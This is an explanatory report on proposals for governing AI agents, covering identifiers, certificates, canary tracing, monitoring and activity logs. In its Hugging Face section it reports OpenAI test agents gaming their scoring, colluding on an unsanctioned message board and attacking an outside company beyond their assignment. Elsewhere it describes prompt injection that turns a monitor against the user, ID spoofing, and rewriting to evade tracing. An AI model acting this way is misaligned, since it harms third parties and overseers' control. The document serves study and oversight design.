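# The case for identifiers, visibility and shared infrastructure for AI agents

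## Why many interacting agents could cause harms that a single agent would not

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world, over many steps and with little human supervision. For example, an agent can find a flight, pay for it and email the itinerary, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. Most safety research focuses on the agent itself, through training, instructions and testing. Between 2023 and 2025, a group of AI governance researchers argued that once agents act in large numbers, societies would also need ways to identify them, learn how people use them and correct their actions from outside. The researchers presented most of their proposals as options to study.

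Five papers make up the core of this work. Alan Chan, of Mila in Montreal and later the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led four of them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) described what makes a system agentic and which harms to expect as systems become more agentic. Later that year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed safety practices for the developer who builds a system, the deployer who runs it and offers it to others, and the user who gives it instructions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compared identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why and how people use agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea of identifiers in detail and recommended only limited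 experiments with them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors at Harvard Law School, the Australian National University and elsewhere, widened the subject to technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world.

### What makes a system an agent

In the 2023 *Harms* paper, Chan and colleagues declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

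- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out the steps.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

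Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the relevant papers, reads them, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer chooses which papers count as relevant, and may not be able to. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they act only inside the factory and affect only the product. Chan and colleagues therefore call them autonomous, but their definition of an agent leaves them out.

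Shavit and colleagues use four different components: the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments in which it can achieve them, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and independent execution, meaning how reliably it succeeds with little human supervision. A program that plays every board game expertly has more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. They treat long time horizons, which have their own heading in the *Harms* paper, only as one thing that makes an environment complex.

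The two lists overlap, but Chan and colleagues mostly describe how people have set a system up, while Shavit and colleagues ask how much it can do. A clumsy system that can make unchecked transfers from a bank account scores high on directness of impact but low on independent execution, because it often gets the transfers wrong. The *Harms* list is probably more useful for thinking about harm, because an incompetent agent with wide access can do plenty of damage. Both teams add that agency in this sense has nothing to do with consciousness.

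### The argument in four premises

1. Agents will be numerous, and they will interact.
2. Their interactions will cause harms that testing one agent does not reveal.
3. Changing the agents themselves, for instance by training them better, is not enough to prevent those harms.
4. Shared systems outside the agents can supply what is missing.

This argument is reconstructed from several papers, none of which sets it out as a list. Some of their proposals would still be justified if one of the premises were false. For example, a swindler's use of a single agent is reason enough to want to trace agents to their users, even if agents never interact. The first two premises concern the harms, and premises 3 and 4 depend on what particular remedies can do.

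In 2023 premise 1 was a forecast, which Chan and colleagues based on incentives. An agent that needs less human attention does the work more cheaply, armed forces fear rivals whose systems decide faster, and researchers win prestige by building more capable agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) added that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training over millions of copies. They also conceded that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that those in use often worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

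That concession is now partly out of date. METR, a group that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that by July 2026 OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents for a single set of cybersecurity tests. Agents are therefore already running in large numbers, at least inside a large laboratory. It is less clear how often agents that belong to different people interact without a human in between, and the argument for that half of the premise still rests mainly on the incentives.

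### Harms that show only in numbers

Interacting agents can cause harm through feedback loops. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) cites that day's automated trading programs as an example of a destabilising loop. Two programs could create a simplified version if each sold some shares whenever the price dropped 1% in a minute. A drop would trigger the first program, its sale would push the price down further and trigger the second, and the second sale would trigger the first program again. The rule is a reasonable way to limit losses. A developer who tests one of the programs against past prices will find nothing wrong, because recorded prices do not move when the program sells.

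In a correlated failure, many systems fail at once, or in the same way, because they share a component, training data or a weakness. This can happen without any loop. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures, until a rare shared fault takes down every chatbot together. As an illustration, suppose 10,000 applications arrive each day and the staff can handle 200 cases. On an ordinary day about 100 applications fail, which uses half the staff's capacity. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so in practice there will never be more than 200 failures in a day. But if a shared fault causes all 10,000 applications to fail, the staff can handle only 200 that day, and 9,800 applicants have to wait. Even if engineers repair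 the fault overnight, ordinary failures still use half the staff's capacity, so clearing the backlog takes 98 days.

This barely changes the average failure rate. If the shared fault strikes one day in a thousand, the long-run rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%. Someone who tests a single chatbot, however carefully, will measure close to 1% and cannot tell whether the arrangement is safe or fragile. Shavit and colleagues point out that employees who ask the company to pay for more staff must therefore argue from a failure that may never have appeared in routine operation. They also cite evidence that shared weaknesses are real, since text crafted to make one language model misbehave can also work on others with similar training.

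The chatbots in this example share a fault but do not interact. *Visibility* refers to "interactions and dependencies" between agents, and premise 2 needs both words because the two problems have different remedies. A pause in trading can break a feedback loop, but it does not help when ten thousand copies of one model are broken. In that case, the company needs spare staff or a second, different system.

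Agents can also create sub-agents to do part of a task. They may do this by calling copies of themselves or by training or programming something new. Each sub-agent can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, and a user who stops the original agent does not necessarily stop its sub-agents. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

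The hardest harms to notice are slow or thinly spread. *Visibility* gives the example of a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, holds interviews, makes the decisions and then assesses the people it hired. A bias in its choices could persist for years, and the worst effects might show up only in combined data from many companies. The nearest real case is in *Harms*, which mentions evidence from 2022 that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. No single rent would have looked like a harm, and effects of this kind are typically hard to prove as well as hard to notice.

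According to *Visibility*, better tests before release would catch only some of these problems, because deployers and users later retrain models, connect them to new tools and wrap them in software that helps them pursue goals. Two instances of one system (running copies with their own users and histories) can also behave quite differently. Hammond and colleagues are more hopeful about testing, and want developers to evaluate agents in groups and simulate large populations of them. If that worked well, premise 2 would still be true, since it concerns tests of one agent, but it would support premise 3 much less. Hammond and colleagues also call for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments, which suggests that this was still uncertain in 2025.

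Hammond and colleagues give a fuller account of these risks, sorting failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that ought to compete, for example in a market, may cooperate (collusion). Seven risk factors can lead to any of these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulties with commitment and trust, emergent agency, and the new security weaknesses of multi-agent systems. The flash crash is an example of destabilising dynamics, and correlated failure falls under network effects. Emergent agency means that a combination of harmless-looking systems has goals or capabilities that none of them has alone. Hammond and colleagues also conclude that agents can end up in conflict even when each serves its own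 user faithfully, because the users want incompatible things. Neither the trading nor the loan example shows this. Chan is the report's second author, so the report is more an extension of the five papers' argument than an independent check on it.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Until 2026, the evidence for premise 2 was mostly analogies, small experiments and older kinds of software. Then OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability, intending each to work in isolation. Through an oversight, some agents had impossible tasks. METR found that about 1,200 agents made contact on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about how they would be scored. OpenAI did not know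 about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked their own scores to run experiments and shared the results with the others. The presence of other agents also seems to have affected what an agent was willing to do. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its assignment but continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it". Nobody could have observed either effect by running a single agent alone, and to that extent the incident is direct evidence for premise 2.

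Some of the behaviour would have shown up in a single agent, though. Many agents, usually those with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, and that search led them to notice the others. A test of one agent on an impossible task would have given some warning.

The incident is also a narrow case, involving one company's agents in an evaluation, where they worked on similar tasks and shared an interest in beating the same scorer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The five papers describe risks from the agents of many independent users, with different developers and aims. Such agents might be much less likely to form a coalition, but if they did, no single company would hold all the records, whereas OpenAI more or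 less did here. METR's figures also need some caution, because three researchers spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, concentrated on a single week of activity, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Is this an ordinary problem?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think societies can handle AI by familiar means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system defies its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a speculative risk. One of their examples is the flash crash, which led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt a market automatically when prices move too far. They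 also list auditing, monitoring and fail-safes as available tools.

Much of this is closer to Chan's position than it first appears. A circuit breaker is outside the trading programs and applies to all of them, so nobody had to improve each program separately. It can work because trades pass through exchanges, which can monitor and stop them. Agents that book, buy and send email across the open internet don't pass through any comparable place. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about dependence on a single model, because an attacker could exploit its weaknesses in every application built on it, as worms once did with Microsoft Windows. They also give a reason to trace harm to its source. They suggest that safety rules have worked better for cars than for social media partly because people can tie a crash to a product fairly easily, while the harms of social media are extremely hard to attribute.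 They say that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks matter far more than catastrophic ones, but they mean risks like job losses and concentrated power, which come from how people and companies use AI and don't require agents to interact.

Disagreement remains over testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, but in July 2026 the harm reached an outside company during testing. They could fairly reply that the strict access limits they also recommend might have prevented it.

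The writer Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change, but he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because they can emerge without even the developers foreseeing them, so he defends extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions on releasing models would gain a few months at most, and that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They admit that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. That makes it somewhat less reassuring to say that the risks are manageable by ordinary measures, since someone still has to put those measures in place before the harm occurs, but it does not establish that agents need new kinds of measures.

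### Who answers for the harm

Other critics object to the word "agent". They call AI agency a myth and say that describing software as acting mystifies the technology and draws attention away from the people who built it and profit from it. In the *Harms* paper, Chan and colleagues share this worry but defend the idea of AI agency. Agency in their sense does not shift moral responsibility from humans to machines. Developers and companies can answer for systems that act on their behalf, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. But developers do not fully control what these systems do, and the paper argues that people who rule out AI agency by definition will fail to notice when they are handing their own agency over to machines.

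The reply works conceptually, but in practice several parties have usually contributed to the harm. Shavit and colleagues describe a user, living outside Japan, who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers too late that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

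Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one human entity, whether a person, a corporation or another legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. This principle covers only direct harms. Someone may still be accountable for a bank's backlog after a shared fault, but nobody is obviously accountable for a general rise in rents. Shavit and colleagues treat correlated failures separately, among the indirect impacts that will probably need measures beyond those they propose.

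For direct harms, a court or regulator would need an agreed standard of conduct to tell who fell short. Shavit and colleagues suggest seven practices that could inform one: checking that an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some, setting cautious default behaviour, keeping its activity legible to the user, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable, and ensuring that people can shut it down. To make actions attributable, they suggest giving each agent instance a unique identifier, much like a business registration.

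## What an agent ID contains and how it is checked

Shavit and colleagues wanted this identifier to be optional, so people could keep using agents anonymously for most purposes. In high-stakes dealings, such as financial transactions, the other party could refuse to proceed without one. The aim was what they called attributability, because users have more reason to prevent harm if others can trace them.

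In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues considered which of an agent's outputs should carry an identifier, who should see it and how specific it should be. The identifier can be a watermark (a hidden pattern) in an image or an extra line in the header of a request to a website. A deployer might label only important outputs, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above some threshold. In a payment, the bank, the payee or both might see the identifier. It could point to one particular agent or only disclose that some agent took part. Disclosure is enough to satisfy a law that requires bots to identify themselves to humans, but someone investigating an incident needs to know which agent was involved.

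Chan and colleagues call the information that goes with an identifier an agent card. A card could describe the underlying system (test results, earlier incidents), the particular instance (its goals, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it) and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator receives complaints about an agent running financial scams, and the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can find the card and ask the deployer to investigate. Fuller cards are more useful but also more intrusive, so they would ask for more information only where the activity is riskier.

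### Identifiers, attributes and copies

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system. An attribute is any information that could pertain to that instance. The ID can include this information directly, such as the deployer's name, or link to it, such as a database of past incidents. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one plane and lets an inspector look up its maintenance history.

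An instance here is roughly one chat session. Suppose one session has read a web page containing a prompt injection, which is text an attacker planted to give the agent new instructions. An ID for the whole system could not distinguish that session from the unaffected ones.

Chan and colleagues assume that a basic identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Two sessions of a travel assistant might be `travel4:1001` and `travel4:1002`. A counterparty can use the first part to look up facts about the system and the whole string to report one session. The attributes they tentatively suggest are a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

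Users can copy and combine software freely, so the scheme needs rules for what happens to the ID:

- Reloading a saved chat: the old ID stays, because earlier incidents may help to explain how the instance behaves now.
- Branching: if a user regenerates an answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original.
- Combining several instances into one: the composite gets a new ID with links to its parts, which may still be running separately.
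- Fine-tuning, which means training the system further: the result gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one, because its behaviour may have changed.

These rules work only where the deployer notices what the user is doing. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, which loses the link between the two. If someone combines instances from two deployers on a home computer, neither deployer can see the composite. Deployers could search for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider that invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

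### How a counterparty can check an ID

Suppose an agent contacts a bank and presents an ID that names a reputable deployer as its author. The bank can rely on the ID only if four conditions hold. Three of these each correspond to an attack, and Chan and colleagues suggest an existing technology as a possible defence against each one.

| Condition | Attack | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The bank receives the same ID that the author created | Tampering: someone alters the ID on its way to the bank | TLS, the encryption that already protects web traffic |
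| The named author really created it | ID spoofing: someone forges an ID in the deployer's name | A digital signature, with a trusted third party confirming who owns the key |
| The ID belongs to this instance | Instance spoofing: someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent | Binding the ID to particular outputs, as the C2PA standard does for claims about where content comes from |
| The bank trusts the author | | None proposed |

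An attacker can copy an entire ID, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent this instance spoofing, the ID also has to be bound to particular messages.

An ID can pass all these checks and still mislead. OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card from the first release, so an ID linking to that card would have had a valid signature but outdated information. Chan and colleagues suggest auditing the attributes regularly. An agent's ID would also pass if an attacker had hijacked the agent by prompt injection, since it is still the same instance. Cryptography can establish where an ID came from, but the bank usually wants to know whether the agent is safe to deal with.

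### Why existing labels are not enough

Many services already require an agent to send an API token, a string that shows which customer it is working for, but each service issues its own tokens. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that collects recommendations from many websites and starts to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading other services. Each site can cancel the agent's token, but the agent can move on to new sites, and nobody can tell from the tokens that a dozen complaints concern the same agent. If every site had received the same ID, the deployer could connect the complaints and shut the agent down.

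Other labels were designed for different purposes. Watermarks indicate that AI produced some content, but not which system produced it. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and behavioural tests that websites use to keep programs out, can at best detect that a visitor is not human. An IP address, the number that directs internet traffic to a device or network, can change, and several people may share one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, notes that access tokens cannot link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

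### Tracing a scam call

The parent links matter most when one agent hands out work to others. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of telephone scams, which might go as follows (the identifiers are invented):

1. A user tells an agent, A:17, to run telephone scams. A:17 starts two sub-agents, B:402 and C:88, at two different deployers.
2. Each sub-agent asks a telephone service for a connection and sends its ID, which names its deployer and links to A:17.
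3. The service connects the calls and stores the caller's ID in the record of each call.
4. Victims complain to the service, which informs the police. The call records list two callers that seem unrelated, but both IDs link to A:17.
5. The police approach the deployers, with a warrant if they need private logs, and the deployer of A:17 finds the user's account.

The telephone service never needs to know who the user is. But a swindler could choose deployers that do not issue IDs, or run the sub-agents privately. Chan and colleagues reply that the service could demand an ID before connecting anyone. That would keep out callers without an ID, but the service would have no obvious way to tell when an ID was missing its parent link.

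They also concede that the police might manage without IDs. If the telephone service keeps the callers' IP addresses, investigators can ask internet providers to trace them, though this could take more time and effort and might require a warrant. On a conservative view, then, IDs only save time in this case. The saving could be large if scams became numerous enough to overwhelm investigators, but the example does not show that they would.

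### Linking an ID to a person

Identity binding authenticates a person or organisation and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. An agent can have an ID without it. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to car registration, where a registry links a number plate to a driver. The person's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent. The agent might also be bound to an employer, or to an insurer that has agreed to cover some of its actions.

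Binding would help victims obtain redress and make it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Binding also requires someone to collect and store personal information, which creates privacy risks, so they do not recommend it for every use of agents.

### Certificates, and the lesson of TRUSTe

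Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Counterparties would see the certificate through the agent's ID, and they need to check both that the claim is true and that it applies to the agent they are dealing with.

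Some claims about an agent are much easier to certify than others. An auditor can probably establish which tools an agent can access, but nobody can yet give a useful guarantee that it will never violate a safety constraint. An auditor might have to read an agent's entire history, including the user's private material, to certify that it is free of prompt injections. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests testing the live agent instead. Certificates can also go out of date as an agent operates, so someone must be able to revoke them.

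The certifier may be unreliable. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, gave privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but Chan and colleagues report that it often did not. They also cite Edelman (2009), who found evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

This can happen through adverse selection, when untrustworthy sites are more likely than honest ones to apply for a seal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are untrustworthy, and 20 of them apply, along with 95 of the 950 honest sites. If the certifier accepts everyone, about 17% of the sites with a seal are untrustworthy (20 of 115), compared with about 3% of the rest (30 of 885). The certifier would have to reject 15 of the 20 untrustworthy applicants to get the sites with a seal down to the overall rate of 5% untrustworthy.

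Agents could easily face the same problem, since a swindler's agent needs a certificate more than a well-known bank's agent does. A certifier that doesn't check applicants' claims could leave counterparties worse off than having no certifier. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they check claims. The TRUSTe evidence concerns one company and one kind of claim, so it justifies testing certifiers but not abandoning certificates.

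### Stolen, borrowed and unread IDs

If IDs were common but insecure, an attacker could send spam or break into computers under somebody else's ID. The innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should probably not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

Users can also lend an ID on purpose, though the risk that the borrower will ruin its reputation deters this somewhat. But the owner of a trusted agent could instead buy something and pass it on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager, and no ID would reveal it.

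Agents that people run for themselves have no deployer to issue an ID. Without another source of IDs, services that require them would lock these users out or force them to use a deployer. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections, as a model for a service that could issue IDs to such agents. An automatic issuer would solve only part of the problem, because Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a web address, which a dishonest site can also do.

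People may not read agent IDs, since internet users often ignore signs that a site is untrustworthy. Software could check the IDs instead, as browsers check certificates and warn users when a site's certificate is invalid. But a browser only has to test whether a certificate is valid, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what information in an ID would justify refusing to deal with an agent.

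These problems help explain why they recommend only limited experiments. For example, a payment service might still serve an agent without an ID but restrict how many requests it can make.

### Tracing agents that carry no ID

IDs do little against people who refuse to use them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent after it has started causing trouble, without requiring anyone to register in advance. The paper came out in May and was later revised to discuss the attack on Hugging Face, which was attributed only when Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their separate investigations. Nothing in the attack traffic had given Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible.

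The method works because many capable agents send what they read to a model hosted by a company, which logs each call against a customer account. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal (a "canary") where the agent will read it, then asks the model companies to search their logs for that signal within a short period. Each company runs the search itself, so the investigator does not see other customers' conversations.

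A random reference code is enough if the agent's owner is merely careless. An exact search found every code that the researchers planted in conversations. A criminal owner could use software to paraphrase everything before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. To counter this, the investigator secretly picks several traits from a larger set, such as the caller's mood, the topic and the writing style, and works them into the material. Paraphrasing tends to preserve these traits, and the agent needs many of them to do its job. The company reports any session in which it detects at least a minimum number of the chosen traits.

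Chocron and colleagues tested this on scraped web pages, synthetic conversations and hacking exercises. With five traits, of which the search required three in conversations and four elsewhere, the results were:

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
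| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the owner knows the full set of possible traits and rewrites any that appear. The attack worked best in conversations, where scams happen. When the search used nine traits instead of five, it still found 84.7% of conversations after this attack, although a looser matching rule may account for part of the gain. The rewriting also removed 28% of the named people, places and other entities and 27% of the numbers, details a scammer may well need.

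Even a low rate of false matches is a serious limitation when the search covers many conversations. If 100,000 conversations were active during the search period, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 wrong matches. A stricter rule, requiring six traits out of nine, cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 wrong matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

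Unlike an agent ID, a canary puts no burden on ordinary users and still works when the owner wants to stay hidden. But a counterparty learns nothing from it before a transaction. The investigator also has to get the canary in front of the agent, and the model companies have to keep logs and cooperate. Agents that run on private hardware escape this method entirely, and they can escape an ID scheme too. The two approaches would probably work best together, with IDs for users who want others to trust their agents and canaries for some of the rest.

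### Official work in the United States

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in February for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Their questions included what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last beyond a single task, and how to bind it to a human's identity. NIST's follow-up post in August, *Back to the Future*, drew on the replies. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

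NIST's August post agrees with the researchers that agents should have their own unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It also agrees that API keys do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains a key can use it, and that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. The post mentions emerging specifications that would carry information about permissions along a chain of humans and agents, much like the parent links in an agent ID. NIST is mainly concerned with access, meaning what an agent may do and on whose authority, whereas Chan and colleagues also want counterparties to see incident histories and test results.

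NIST points out that people commonly give agents their own passwords, so a service sees what appears to be the human user. An agent ID doesn't help if the agent never has to disclose that it is an agent. The 2024 design gives this problem less attention. NIST thinks consumers will keep sharing their credentials unless the secure method is the easy one. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to websites, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents rely on are still maturing.

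So far the official work mostly concerns agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues chose to begin with companies' and agencies' own agents, over which an organisation has more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. NIST's initial project therefore does not cover the scam-call example, where the telephone service has no prior relationship with the agents that contact it. According to the August post, existing protocols can handle many of the internal cases, but work on binding consumers' agents to their users is at an early stage. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

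## Monitoring and activity logs, and who may see them

An ID can link an action to an agent only if somebody notices or records the action. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues therefore also consider real-time monitoring and activity logs. All three measures serve what the paper calls visibility, meaning information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them.

They prefer "visibility" to "transparency" only because they think regulators use it somewhat more often. Explainability is a separate matter of whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. A bank with a complete record of an agent's payments has good visibility, even if nobody can explain why the agent paid one supplier before another.

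People already keep track of those who act for them. Employers review their employees' work, shareholders rely on audits, and citizens request government records. Chan and colleagues want similar monitoring for agents, including those that an organisation builds for its own use. Monitoring these internal agents may matter most in places like banks and cloud computing companies. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents of this kind.

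### Watching now or investigating later

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks the bad ones. It need not store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once without anyone keeping a log of the chat. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, provided that the customers accepted monitoring for abuse. (Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.)

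Monitoring works best when the rules are clear. A monitor can catch an agent that uses a forbidden tool, leaks a card number or exceeds a usage cap. It can also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for instance by making very large payments or running many sub-agents. This influence may be harmless, but it means any failure would do more damage, so the deployer could pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud.

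A monitor misses any problem that nobody can recognise as it happens. The hiring agent described earlier, which develops a bias over several years, might never break a rule in any single decision. To find the bias, an investigator needs activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs and sometimes changes to the agent itself. Logs come too late to block an action, but they let people search for problems they did not know about when the agent acted.

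Deployers' logs would be better for learning how a tool affected an agent, and service providers' logs for learning what agents did with the tool. Both may have to keep their records long after the agent has stopped running, because some harms develop slowly. If the user starts a new agent with the old one's memory, an investigator may also need to combine the two agents' records.

Users benefit from logs too. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers give each user a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent much less than asking for approval at every step, but the user sees a mistake only after it has happened. Shavit and colleagues therefore want actions that users review only afterwards to be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

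### Two pricing agents

Some harms can't be seen in any one agent's records, however detailed, so a monitor would have to combine records from several agents. Chan and colleagues mention price collusion and suggest correlated price movements as a possible warning sign.

Two shops, Alder and Birch, sell the same kettle. Each pays $20 wholesale and charges $25. Their pricing agents come from different deployers. Every Monday, Alder's agent raises the price by $1, then reverses the increase on Tuesday if Birch has not followed. Alder has set a ceiling of $35. Birch's agent checks Alder's price every hour and matches it.

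On the first Monday, Alder raises its price to $26, Birch matches it within the hour, and both keep the new price. After ten Mondays, both shops charge $35. Customers pay 40% more and each shop's margin has tripled, although the wholesale price has not changed and the agents have never exchanged a message.

Either agent would be harmless with a different rival. If Birch had held its price at $25, Alder's agent would have reversed its price increase every Tuesday. If Alder had been cutting prices, Birch's agent would have matched the cuts. A monitor at Alder's deployer sees a series of small price tests, while one at Birch's deployer sees ordinary price matching.

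The prices themselves are public, so either deployer could notice that they move together. That is weak evidence, though. If the wholesale price had also risen by $1 a week, the two shops' prices could have climbed in exactly the same way for an innocent reason, with a correlation of 1 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs several kinds of information:

| Information | Alder's deployer | Birch's deployer |
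|---|---|---|
| Both shops' prices over time | Yes, if its agent reads Birch's prices | Yes, because its agent reads Alder's prices |
| What Alder's agent was told to do | Yes | No |
| What Birch's agent was told to do | No | Yes |
| What each shop pays wholesale | Alder's cost at most | Birch's cost at most |
| Whether an agent sets the rival's prices | Not without an identifier | Not without an identifier |

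An online marketplace or a competition authority could collect the prices without help from either deployer. If the price changes carried agent IDs, it would also know that agents had made them and which deployers to ask for logs. Chan and colleagues discuss price correlation under real-time monitoring, but calculating a correlation requires keeping earlier prices, so a monitor that stores nothing is not enough for harms of this kind.

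### Weaknesses of automatic monitors

People cannot review agents' actions as fast as agents take them. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that the deployer or the user set up a second AI system to check the first one's reasoning and actions. If this monitor uses the same model and reads everything the agent writes, it may roughly double the running cost, and add more if it also writes out its own reasoning. Shavit and colleagues worry that deployers who compete on price will cut monitoring to a minimum.

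A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might not reliably detect some kinds of misbehaviour by the agent. This may not always be a problem, because recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly.

The monitor can also fail together with the agent. Suppose a web page contains a prompt injection that instructs any AI system reading it to send the user's files to a stranger and report nothing unusual. The monitor has to read the page to check the agent's work, so it may follow the same instructions and leave the theft unreported. Planted text cannot change a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, but the rule catches only what its author foresaw. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee in general.

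### What developers disclose

Outsiders can learn little about how closely companies watch their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, with 45 entries of public information for each. Twelve were chat assistants that can use tools, five worked through a browser or directly on a user's device, and thirteen automated work inside businesses. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. The share of missing safety entries was highest for the business agents (66%) and lowest for the chat assistants (44%).

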